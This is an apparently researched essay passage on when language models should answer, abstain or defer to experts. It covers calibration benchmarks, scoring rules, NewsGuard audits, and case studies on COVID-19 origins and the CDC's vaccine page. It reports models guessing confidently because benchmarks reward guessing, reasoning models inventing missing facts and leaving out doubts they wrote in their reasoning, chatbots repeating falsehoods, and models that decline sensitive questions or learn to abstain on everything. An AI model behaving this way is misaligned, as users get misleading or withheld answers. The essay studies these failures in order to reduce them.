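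UA-Bench, an April 2026 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, avoids the calculation by having models name the cause themselves. The unanswerable items include questions with no objective answer and mathematical problems with a missing number. The answerable ones include olympiad problems and factual questions that normally require a search, though the models could not search. Whether a question counts as too hard depends on the model. If a model fails an answerable question, its correct response would have been to admit that the question was beyond it.

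On factual questions, most models, including Gemini 3 Flash, were better at spotting a flawed question than at admitting ignorance. Newer models were not clearly better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.2 out of 100 at spotting flawed questions and 66.6 at admitting ignorance, while its later GPT-5 mini scored 69.8 and 48.9.

Models sometimes mistook gaps in their own knowledge for flaws in the question, and sometimes did the reverse. To answer one question, they had to identify the joke someone removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The page history contains the answer, but models that couldn't give it often described the question as vague or unverifiable. Another problem gave one chocolate maker's speed only as a multiple of a second maker's and omitted the second speed. Models used algebraic symbols for the missing speeds, then attributed the failure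 to their own inability to find the values.

Training also helped. Ren and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen3 model for right answers and right labels, and penalized it for confident errors. Its score for recognizing its own limits rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on mathematical problems, and from 7.6 to 20.7 on factual questions, which the training did not include.

The death toll in Viacha on the first night fits neither label. The question was clear and had one true answer, unlike a problem with a missing number, but a more capable model still couldn't have answered it. The three cases also call for different responses. If a question is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user meant. If the model lacks knowledge, it can search. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, it can give only a provisional answer. A high score on UA-Bench would be good evidence that a model can tell the first two cases apart,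 but only weak evidence that it can recognize the third.

### Questions without an answer key

All these calibration scores, including the Brier score, require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which no one can do without an accepted answer. A developer who uses a model's confidence on an unsettled question has to assume that an answer given with 80% confidence is as likely to be right as it would be on a test.

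A model that looks well calibrated on a test may still be unable to judge whether its answers are right. Test questions are mostly ones on which written sources agree, because otherwise the test's makers could not have decided which answers were correct. If a model's confidence measured how often a claim appears in its training text, the model could still look well calibrated on such a test, because the most repeated answer is usually the true one. On a disputed scientific finding, its confidence would then reflect how popular each view is rather than how likely it is to be true, and no test with an answer key would have revealed the problem.

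The evidence on transfer is mixed. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues carried over from trivia to other factual questions but not to mathematical reasoning. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one mixture of questions won't transfer directly to another, and recommends recalibrating it for each subject. That requires questions from the same subject with known answers. If a model is right on 65% of the test questions where it states 80% confidence, a developer can replace 80% with 65%, but would have no data to show if the true figure on disputed questions were 40%.

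A model's confidence percentages may be better at ranking its answers than at estimating the chance that each is right. In the study of mathematical conjectures, where the model had no answers to copy, the percentages were far too high, but problems near the top of the scale were still more likely to be solved. A developer would therefore have more reason to use the percentages to choose which unsettled questions to research further than to show them to users. However, this evidence comes from one model and nine solved problems.

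### Forecasts as a test

Forecasting questions partly solve the problem of having no known answers to score a model against. Nobody can look up the result of next month's election, so a model has to give a probability, which researchers can score once the votes are counted.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The models saw only the text of each question and could not search. All the outcomes were already known, about half of them only since mid-2025, which was meant to be after the models' training data ended. On that later half, always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have given a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, an improvement of 11% to 15%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than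 the constant forecast.

According to the dates Li and colleagues give, Opus 4.1 was the only one of the four Claude models with a training cutoff before all of the later events. The others could have learned some of the outcomes in training. But Opus 4.1 scored best, so leaked outcomes probably don't explain the improvement.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on live forecasts, which rules out such leaks. Strong models had an ECE of 0.05 (5 points) or less, far below the 17-point gap Sánchez measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leading commercial models' Brier scores were similar to the betting market's. But all models scored between 0.18 and 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 they would get by stating 50% every time. The best forecasts were therefore well calibrated but only modestly good at predicting which events would happen.

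These results show that models can be well calibrated when no answer exists yet, but not that the same models would be well calibrated about a disputed fact. A question about next month is obviously uncertain, which may prompt a model to hedge, whereas "How many people died in the explosion?" sounds like it has a settled answer even if the death toll is disputed.

A closer test would ask about events that had already happened but were still unclear. Researchers could give a model only what had been published by midnight on 4 September, ask how likely it was that more than ten people had died in Viacha, and score the answer against the count of 15 from 29 September. With several hundred such events, they could directly measure the model's calibration on unsettled facts.

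Even this test would cover only questions that someone eventually settles, and those may be easier than the rest. Some scientific disputes last for decades. The test would also fail where people distrust the body that supplies the outcome. If a government undercounts the dead after a disaster, for example, a model could earn an excellent calibration score by predicting the official toll, and the test would not measure its confidence about the true number.

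## When should a model decline to answer?

A model should decline when the harm it can expect to do by being wrong outweighs the good it can expect to do by being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − k(1 − p)

points. This is more than zero, so answering beats abstaining, only if

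p > k / (1 + k)

The fraction on the right is the confidence threshold, which is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns an average of 0.6 points at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 3, but loses an average of 1 point at k = 9.

k depends on what people do with the answer. Someone who is curious about last night's football score loses little if the model gets it wrong, so k might be 1 or less, and a model that is 60% sure should answer. A parent who asks how much of a drug to give a child may act on the answer within minutes. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 99, and the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The football score matters more to someone about to pay out on a bet, but the model usually can't tell who is asking, so its developer has to choose one threshold that suits everyone who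 sends the same question.

The rule also works only if the model is well calibrated. An overconfident model will answer questions that it should have declined.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and models, so they end up selecting for guessing.

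Kalai and colleagues start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. The model picks up spelling and the names of capital cities because they recur, but no pattern would let it infer a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Facts about obscure people and places are often of this kind. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know them, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages that.

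*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column applies the scoring rule with k = 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
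| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5 mini. Its higher accuracy did not come from greater knowledge, because when Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. But GPT-5 mini still answered too often, even for k = 1, because only 43% of its answers were right when it was allowed to decline.

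They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. In the 2025 version, the instruction is to answer only if more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold formula solved for k, so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 (the 2025 version mistakenly prints 2). A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and decline otherwise, and a test can check whether it does both.

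Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time. They also added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring was included in the questions, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

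Stating the penalty also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions at k = 1. At k = 3 and k = 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. The models had the threshold but overestimated how often their chance of being right exceeded it.

One objection to the proposal is that people who use chatbots rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a model that abstains well when given the penalty may still misjudge how harmful a mistake about a drug dose would be. The experiment also shows only that different scoring would favour a more cautious model, not that existing scores caused the overconfidence. Training on people's preferences is another likely cause, since it made confident errors far more common in the small models that Huang and colleagues studied.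 Any such scoring also needs an answer key, so developers have to hope that caution learned on settled questions carries over to unsettled ones.

Some benchmarks already penalize mistakes. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A model scores 100 if it gets everything right, −100 if it gets everything wrong, and 0 if it always abstains or is wrong as often as it is right. This scoring corresponds to k = 1. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero in late 2025, and the leader scored 13.

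By late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. The lowest "hallucination rate" was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. This rate is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that were wrong answers rather than abstentions. The blog Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5's rate as 86%. If so, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, for a score of about 20 (57 minus 37). It beat the previous autumn's leader because it answered more questions correctly, but it still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

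### Between an answer and "I don't know"

Scoring with only three outcomes leaves out most of the useful responses to an unsettled question. Late on the first night in Viacha, officials had confirmed two deaths and reported at least seven people missing. The table shows some answers a model could have given about the final toll. The probabilities and values are invented for illustration. Each score is the probability that the answer is true times the answer's value, minus k times the probability that it is false.

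| Answer | Chance it is true | Value if true | Score at k = 3 | Score at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly nine died | 30% | 1.0 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| Between five and 20 died | 90% | 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| At least two died | 99% | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A vaguer answer is worth less but is more likely to be true. At k = 3 the range is the best choice, and at k = 9 the lower bound is. "I don't know" is never the best answer in this example, because the model always has something safe and useful to say. In Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version of this idea, the ideal model gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. If asked for a birthday, it might say "sometime in autumn" instead of guessing a date.

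A model can also answer the part it knows and say what would settle the rest. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The model can't name a dose without the dog's weight, but it can explain that the dose in milligrams is five times the weight in kilograms, ask what the dog weighs, and suggest confirming the result with the vet. For the toll in Viacha, the model could have said that the number would stay uncertain until rescuers had found the missing people.

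This approach suits scientific claims because they often combine several assertions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had a language model split each claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, such as that a study covered the right patients and found the stated effect. A second program compared each condition with sentences from the evidence. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the system called a claim supported only if the evidence backed every critical condition, and refuted if the evidence contradicted any of them. Otherwise, it reported that there was too little information. The stricter test for support reflects the assumption that endorsing an ineffective treatment is worse than rejecting a good one, so the two errors have different values of k.

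The system then abstained altogether if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and should also reduce the error rate among those answers. Across six language models and two datasets, Abdaljalil and colleagues found that abstention cut errors substantially at moderate coverage, whereas the choice of model made only a modest difference to accuracy. One weakness is that the system bases its confidence only on the condition with the clearest evidence. On PubMedQA, the other dataset, the system answers "yes" if at least one condition is supported and none is contradicted, so its confidence in a "yes" can be high even when it has no evidence for the claim's other conditions.

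### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

AbstentionBench is the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and tested 20 models. In the benchmark, a model should abstain when the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the facts may have changed since training, the question is subjective, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intention is unclear. A small language model judged whether each response counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

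The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows and struggled with the other groups. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason at length before answering with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, they often invented it and solved the problem anyway.

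This happened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. More reasoning made one of the models more accurate, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. The written reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this happens because training on problems with checkable answers rewards only definite solutions.

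Instructions can partly correct this. A standing instruction that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model without making them much more likely to abstain wrongly. But it may not work in situations it doesn't describe. AbstentionBench counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, so a high score doesn't show whether the response helped the person who asked.

Later work has tried to explain why reasoning models behave this way and to change how developers train them. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. The 83 participants whose responses they analysed sorted questions into answerable and not definitively answerable, and took about as long over both kinds. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable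 ones, and all of them abstained less reliably than people did. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they chose between two buttons while the models had to compose a reply, though the models' instructions mentioned that information might be missing.

The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect the missing information, and the rest was often redundant. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward that penalized reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models could still answer ordinary questions. The training and test questions came from the same two collections, so the gain might be smaller on other types of questions.

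A more direct approach is to reward abstention itself. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c points for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". This is the same rule on a different scale, with c equal to the threshold. The scoring worked badly with the usual training methods. In a maze with an easy safe exit, a small neural network learned to take that exit every time if c was 0.3 or more, and hardly ever if c was 0.1. Language models trained on mathematics could also end up always abstaining. A model that almost never attempts a problem has almost no successes to learn from.

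Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which pushes a model that always abstains toward attempting answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

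These figures also imply that at most about two-thirds of the answers the model still gave were right. A model that kept to an 80% threshold would have been right more often. Even so, the result weakens the case that training a model to reason unavoidably makes it overconfident. It also removes a practical doubt about Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because a change of scoring can work in training if the method suits it.

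Search can make a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues attribute this drop to models that keep searching when no search could help and then treat loosely related pages as evidence.

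The average overstates the problem because one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight together fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. On questions whose answers are unknown, those eight abstained about 63% of the time both with and without search. Most of their decline came from questions with false premises and questions that lacked a detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which a model could sensibly answer by naming the capitals of both the country and the US state.

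Models abstained much more often when the search results included a page indicating that the question had no answer. Scholars write such pages about famous unsolved problems, but an hour after an explosion, there may be no page indicating that nobody has counted the dead. The model then has to infer this from what the search results lack.

### Chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. According to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and 0% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

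The headline omits that the chatbots also refuted the false claim more often, in 51% of cases in August 2024 and 65% a year later. Right and wrong answers both increased because the chatbots declined to answer less often. Whether that was progress depends on k, the harm of repeating a falsehood relative to the good of refuting one. The average score per question was 0.51 − 0.18k in 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35k in 2025, and the two are equal when k is about 0.8. If k is higher than that, the 2024 chatbots were better. At k = 3 they scored −0.03, compared with −0.40 a year later.

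However, the size of the change is uncertain. For NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims and test each one with three prompts, so every chatbot gets 30 prompts. One prompt asks neutrally, one assumes that the claim is true, and one imitates someone who wants to produce misinformation. A third of the prompts therefore test a chatbot's willingness to help a propagandist more than its knowledge of the facts. NewsGuard also counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a warning to be careful.

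With so few claims, results vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put repeated falsehoods at 20%, one month before the 35% figure. That jump is nearly as large as the rise over the whole year, although the July audit covered 11 chatbots instead of ten. The fall in non-responses is more convincing because they were already down to 5% in July.

Averages also hide large differences between products. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in three of its 30 answers (10%), according to The Decoder. Perplexity repeated almost half of the false claims, though it had refuted every one a year earlier.

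NewsGuard blames a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search, stopped declining to answer, and began to draw on unreliable pages. This is plausible, but the companies also replaced the underlying models during the year, and the audits used different false claims. Search had a small average effect in an experiment by Xie and colleagues, which suggests that search alone did not end the refusals, although that experiment used Wikipedia by default rather than the open web. Some of the earlier refusals also had little to do with uncertainty. NewsGuard mentions chatbots that cited a training cutoff or would not discuss sensitive topics.

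NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that in August they did well on 30 questions about state propaganda. The two tests used different questions, so their results don't establish a trend.

NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, which is reasonable for its own questions because its analysts choose provably false claims and a good answer would identify them as false. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that in an earlier audit of 570 prompts about Russian disinformation, NewsGuard grouped 144 refusals with 245 refutations as responses without misinformation. A refusal can therefore count for or against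 a chatbot, depending on the audit. Neither convention suits a truly unsettled question, because declining to pick a side may be the most accurate response.

### What silence costs

Many people who get no answer from the model will ask someone else, but so far abstaining has earned zero points, as if they all went without an answer. Suppose instead that everyone the model turns away consults another source and believes it. If that source is right with probability q, abstaining earns q − k(1 − q), and the model should answer whenever its own probability of being right, p, is greater than q. The penalty k for a wrong answer no longer affects the decision, because people risk the same harm from a wrong answer elsewhere.

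More realistically, only a fraction f of people look elsewhere. The threshold then becomes a weighted average:

(1 − f) × k/(1 + k) + f × q

With k = 9, the original threshold is 90%. If half of the people turn to a social media feed that is right 60% of the time, the threshold drops to 75%. If they turn to a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, it rises to 94.5%. A model can raise the threshold by naming a good source when it declines. "Ask a pharmacist" is better than "I don't know" because it makes people more likely to find the right answer, but this only works when a better source exists.

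Declining to answer can also favour whichever claim came first. NewsGuard (2025) found in its June audit that false claims about fast-moving events often spread before reliable reporting appeared. Someone who has seen a false claim and gets no answer from a chatbot is likely to keep believing it. The ministry's first statement about Viacha was that nobody was injured. A model could have corrected this without knowing the death toll, but one that refused to discuss casualties until there was a final count would have left it unchallenged for 25 days.

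Finally, a model may say "I don't know" because an answer would annoy someone, which Anthropic condemns as epistemic cowardice. From the outside, this looks like honest doubt. A developer could test for it by comparing politically sensitive questions with neutral ones on which the model's internal confidence is the same. If the model declines the sensitive ones more often, uncertainty can't explain the difference. A greater risk of harm might explain it, since a higher k justifies a higher threshold, but then the developer should be able to say what the harm is.

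## When should a model follow expert consensus?

A model that decides to answer an unsettled question can often take its answer from people who have studied the subject. This is generally sensible because, as Goldman (2001) explains in *Experts*, a layperson usually lacks some of the facts from which an expert reasons, can't tell how strongly those facts support the conclusion, and doesn't know most of the objections to it.

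A layperson who overrules experts is likely to be wrong. Suppose the experts in a field are right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a layperson is right on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the layperson is right on 6% of questions (0.6 × 0.1), and only the experts are right on 36% (0.4 × 0.9). They therefore disagree on 42% of questions, and the layperson is right in one in seven of those disagreements.

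The calculation assumes that the experts are right 90% of the time. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why an expert's judgement should count as evidence at all. He had argued in 2013 that expert opinions are only slightly more accurate than chance. If the experts were right only 60% of the time, the layperson would be right in half of the disagreements. Mizrahi's objection is serious in fields such as long-range political forecasting, where experts seldom learn promptly that they were wrong, but much weaker in astronomy. A model should therefore check how often the field has been right on similar questions before deferring to its experts.

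### Choosing between rival experts

When experts disagree, a model cannot get a direct answer by deferring to them. The philosopher Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts, and a model can use all five to some extent.

One way to choose between disagreeing experts is to compare the quality of their arguments. Most of their premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that only insiders can judge whether they are true. But a novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on a quick, smooth delivery, because a skilled debater may not be an expert. A model can often judge the arguments better than a novice can, because it was trained on much of the technical literature and can follow many of the esoteric steps. However,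 it has access only to what people have written down, so a fringe claim can look unanswered because no specialist thought it worth rebutting.

A novice can also count how many other experts support each side. Goldman shows that an additional expert adds no evidence if that person would have been just as likely to agree with a false claim, as with the followers of a guru. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered them, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. A model can count supporters quickly, but it often can't determine which of them reached their view independently.

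Credentials are easy for a model to look up. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have learned the methods and beliefs it already accepts. If the whole field is unsound, its degrees are weak evidence of expertise.

Interests and biases are often easy to discover as well. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising, so the gap doesn't prove dishonesty. A model with web search can check who paid for a study, but it will have more trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to attract funding.

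Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see the answer. If someone's predictions keep coming true, even a novice can conclude that this person has special knowledge. Goldman points out that a juror can't research the records of rival expert witnesses. A model can often look up an expert's record, although a question about a unique event may have no relevant record.

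*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that a novice has little hope of settling a dispute between experts directly, but doubts that judging the experts' reliability will dependably lead to a better-justified belief. This criticism is strongest when the experts on both sides have good credentials, no obvious conflict of interest and similar records. In that case, a model should report the disagreement instead of choosing a side on weak evidence.

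### When equals disagree

Philosophers have also debated what two people should do when they disagree and neither is the expert. "Epistemic peers" are equally well informed about a question and equally good at reasoning about it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends each work out in their heads what everyone in their group owes for a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and both have been equally reliable in the past.

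Conciliationists, such as Christensen and Adam Elga, hold that each friend should move towards the other's view, because both are equally likely to have made the mistake. Steadfast theorists hold that a person may sometimes keep their original view. Thomas Kelly defended one version, on which the friend who calculated correctly may keep believing the answer is $43 because the figures on the bill support it.

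The standard objection to conciliationism is that it undermines itself. Able philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist should become less confident in it. Critics of the steadfast view object that the friend who miscalculated feels just as sure as the one who didn't, so being told to stay put if your reasoning was correct is little help when you can't tell whether it was.

Elga suggests that a person can avoid this problem by setting aside their reasoning about the question and estimating how likely they are to be right when they disagree with this particular adviser. People can usually only guess at this probability, but a developer can measure it for a model. The developer could collect several hundred questions on which experts held a view and which later evidence settled after the model's training ended. If the model disagreed with the experts on 100 of them and was right on 30 of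 those, it should normally follow the experts, however convincing its own reasoning looks in a given case.

Such a test would also help define the "good reason" that Anthropic requires before Claude disagrees with experts. A persuasive argument would not be enough if similar arguments had usually led the model to wrong answers.

### What expert agreement is worth

A model can judge how much weight a consensus deserves by asking whether the experts would still agree if the claim were false. Experts who used different methods probably wouldn't, because a flaw in one method need not affect the others. Open criticism also makes agreement on a false claim less likely. Goldman argues that a scientist who examines a colleague's reasons, looks for overlooked objections and still agrees adds evidence, even without running a separate experiment. A field's record of correcting its mistakes is evidence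 that this criticism works.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they depend on the same funder, would damage their careers by dissenting, or have adopted an early guess that nobody has tested. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. More than a year later, it accepted that the virus could spread through the air. A model answering in March 2020 could have reported the WHO's position and added that the evidence on transmission was only a few months old.

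An expert consensus can still be right under these conditions. For example, a drug may work even though its manufacturer paid for every trial. In such cases, a model should have less confidence in the consensus, but it needs separate evidence before concluding that the opposite is true.

### The origin of COVID-19

Competent organizations still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. One main theory is that the virus passed naturally from animals to people, perhaps at a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals. The other is that it escaped from a Wuhan laboratory where researchers studied bat coronaviruses. The table lists positions that were public by mid-2025.

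| Body | Position | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| WHO expert group (June 2025) | Available evidence favours a natural origin; a laboratory accident remains possible | None; it called the question unresolved |
| US National Intelligence Council and four US agencies (2021, unchanged in 2023) | Natural origin | Low |
| FBI (2021, unchanged in 2023) | Laboratory origin | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory origin | Low |
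| CIA (January 2025) | Laboratory origin more likely | Low |
| Germany's foreign intelligence service (2020, reported by the press in 2025) | Laboratory origin | 80–95% probability |

In US intelligence reports, "low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, which may be fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. It does not mean the conclusion is unlikely. An agency could have low confidence in its conclusion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and still think it 55% or 80% likely. Counting the agencies on each side would therefore be misleading, especially since some of them probably relied on the same reports.

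The WHO group could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested. The missing information included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. Some evidence that could settle the question may therefore exist where outsiders can't examine it.

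The US government's political leaders express more certainty about Covid-19's origin than their agencies did. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", criticizes health officials' use of a 2020 scientific paper that supported a natural origin. In June 2026, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released hundreds of pages of documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a former chief medical adviser to the president, of influencing the intelligence agencies' work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*. In July, the White House accused Fauci of promoting a "preferred narrative" of natural origin, according to the Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026).

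If officials pressured scientists or intelligence analysts in 2020, the early agreement on a natural origin was weaker evidence than it seemed. But that would not show that the virus came from a laboratory. A model should be equally cautious about any new assessment from US agencies, because their analysts now report to officials who have publicly committed to the laboratory theory.

A model that had found only these positions could answer along these lines:

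Nobody has established how COVID-19 began. The published scientific evidence favours a natural origin, partly because many of the earliest known cases were linked to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. But no one has found an infected animal from the market, and China has not released information that could help confirm or rule out a laboratory accident. A WHO expert group leaned towards a natural origin in June 2025 but called the question unresolved. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence, and in January 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin. The White House presents a laboratory leak as fact, which is a stronger claim than the CIA made.

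False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. An answer that only listed the two theories would come close to it, because it would leave out which theory the published evidence favors. But calling the laboratory theory debunked, or repeating the White House's conclusion as fact, would be false certainty. The draft gives a date for each assessment because the CIA has already changed its position once, and a model should search for newer assessments before it answers.

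### When an official body departs from the research

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main US public health agency. Until November 2025, it stated on its web page about autism and vaccines that studies had shown no link between the two, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. On 19 November, the agency replaced that text with a new version, *Autism and Vaccines*. There it called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research had "not ruled out" a contribution from infant vaccines.

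The CDC kept the old claim as a heading, with an asterisk. In the footnote, it attributed this to an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. According to CDC officials cited by CBS News in *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, political appointees in the health department made the change without input from the relevant staff.

A model that repeated whatever the CDC's website said would have reversed its answer overnight. The WHO did not change its position. Eight days after the CDC's change, a WHO committee that examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 found no causal link between vaccines and autism (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025). The committee had reached the same conclusion in several reviews between 2002 and 2012 (WHO, *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence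 review 2010-2025*, 2025).

The CDC's argument is partly right, because researchers have studied some vaccines more thoroughly than others. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. For the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), the CDC acknowledges that earlier reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism. A model should not imply that the evidence is equally extensive for every vaccine.

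But no study can rule out an effect entirely. It can show only that any effect is probably smaller than a certain size. KEYT's *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (2025) describes a Danish study that followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom received an autism diagnosis. The researchers found no significant difference in risk between children who had received the MMR vaccine and those who had not, including among children who might have been prone to a form of regressive autism. This is good evidence against any substantial effect, though it doesn't prove that the vaccine has never contributed to a case of autism.

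The CDC also used some of the evidence selectively. It acknowledged that another large Danish study had found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines. It then highlighted a supplementary result for children born between 2007 and 2018, in which each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons where there is no real effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one. A single result from a long supplement is therefore weak evidence of harm, though it is a reason for another study.

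Deference to the CDC made sense because its specialists reviewed the research and its recommendations had a long record. If the specialists had no part in a change, that record gives little reason to trust the new text, but it may still be a reason to trust unaltered pages that the specialists wrote. Some researchers expect more unreliable statements from the agency, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. A model should therefore judge each page separately instead of trusting or rejecting the whole website.

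There is a risk that a model, or its developer, would use this reasoning to dismiss any official statement it disliked. One safeguard is to ask the same questions about every reversal, whichever party is in power:

- Did new evidence prompt the change?
- Did the agency's specialists take part?
- Do comparable bodies in other countries agree?

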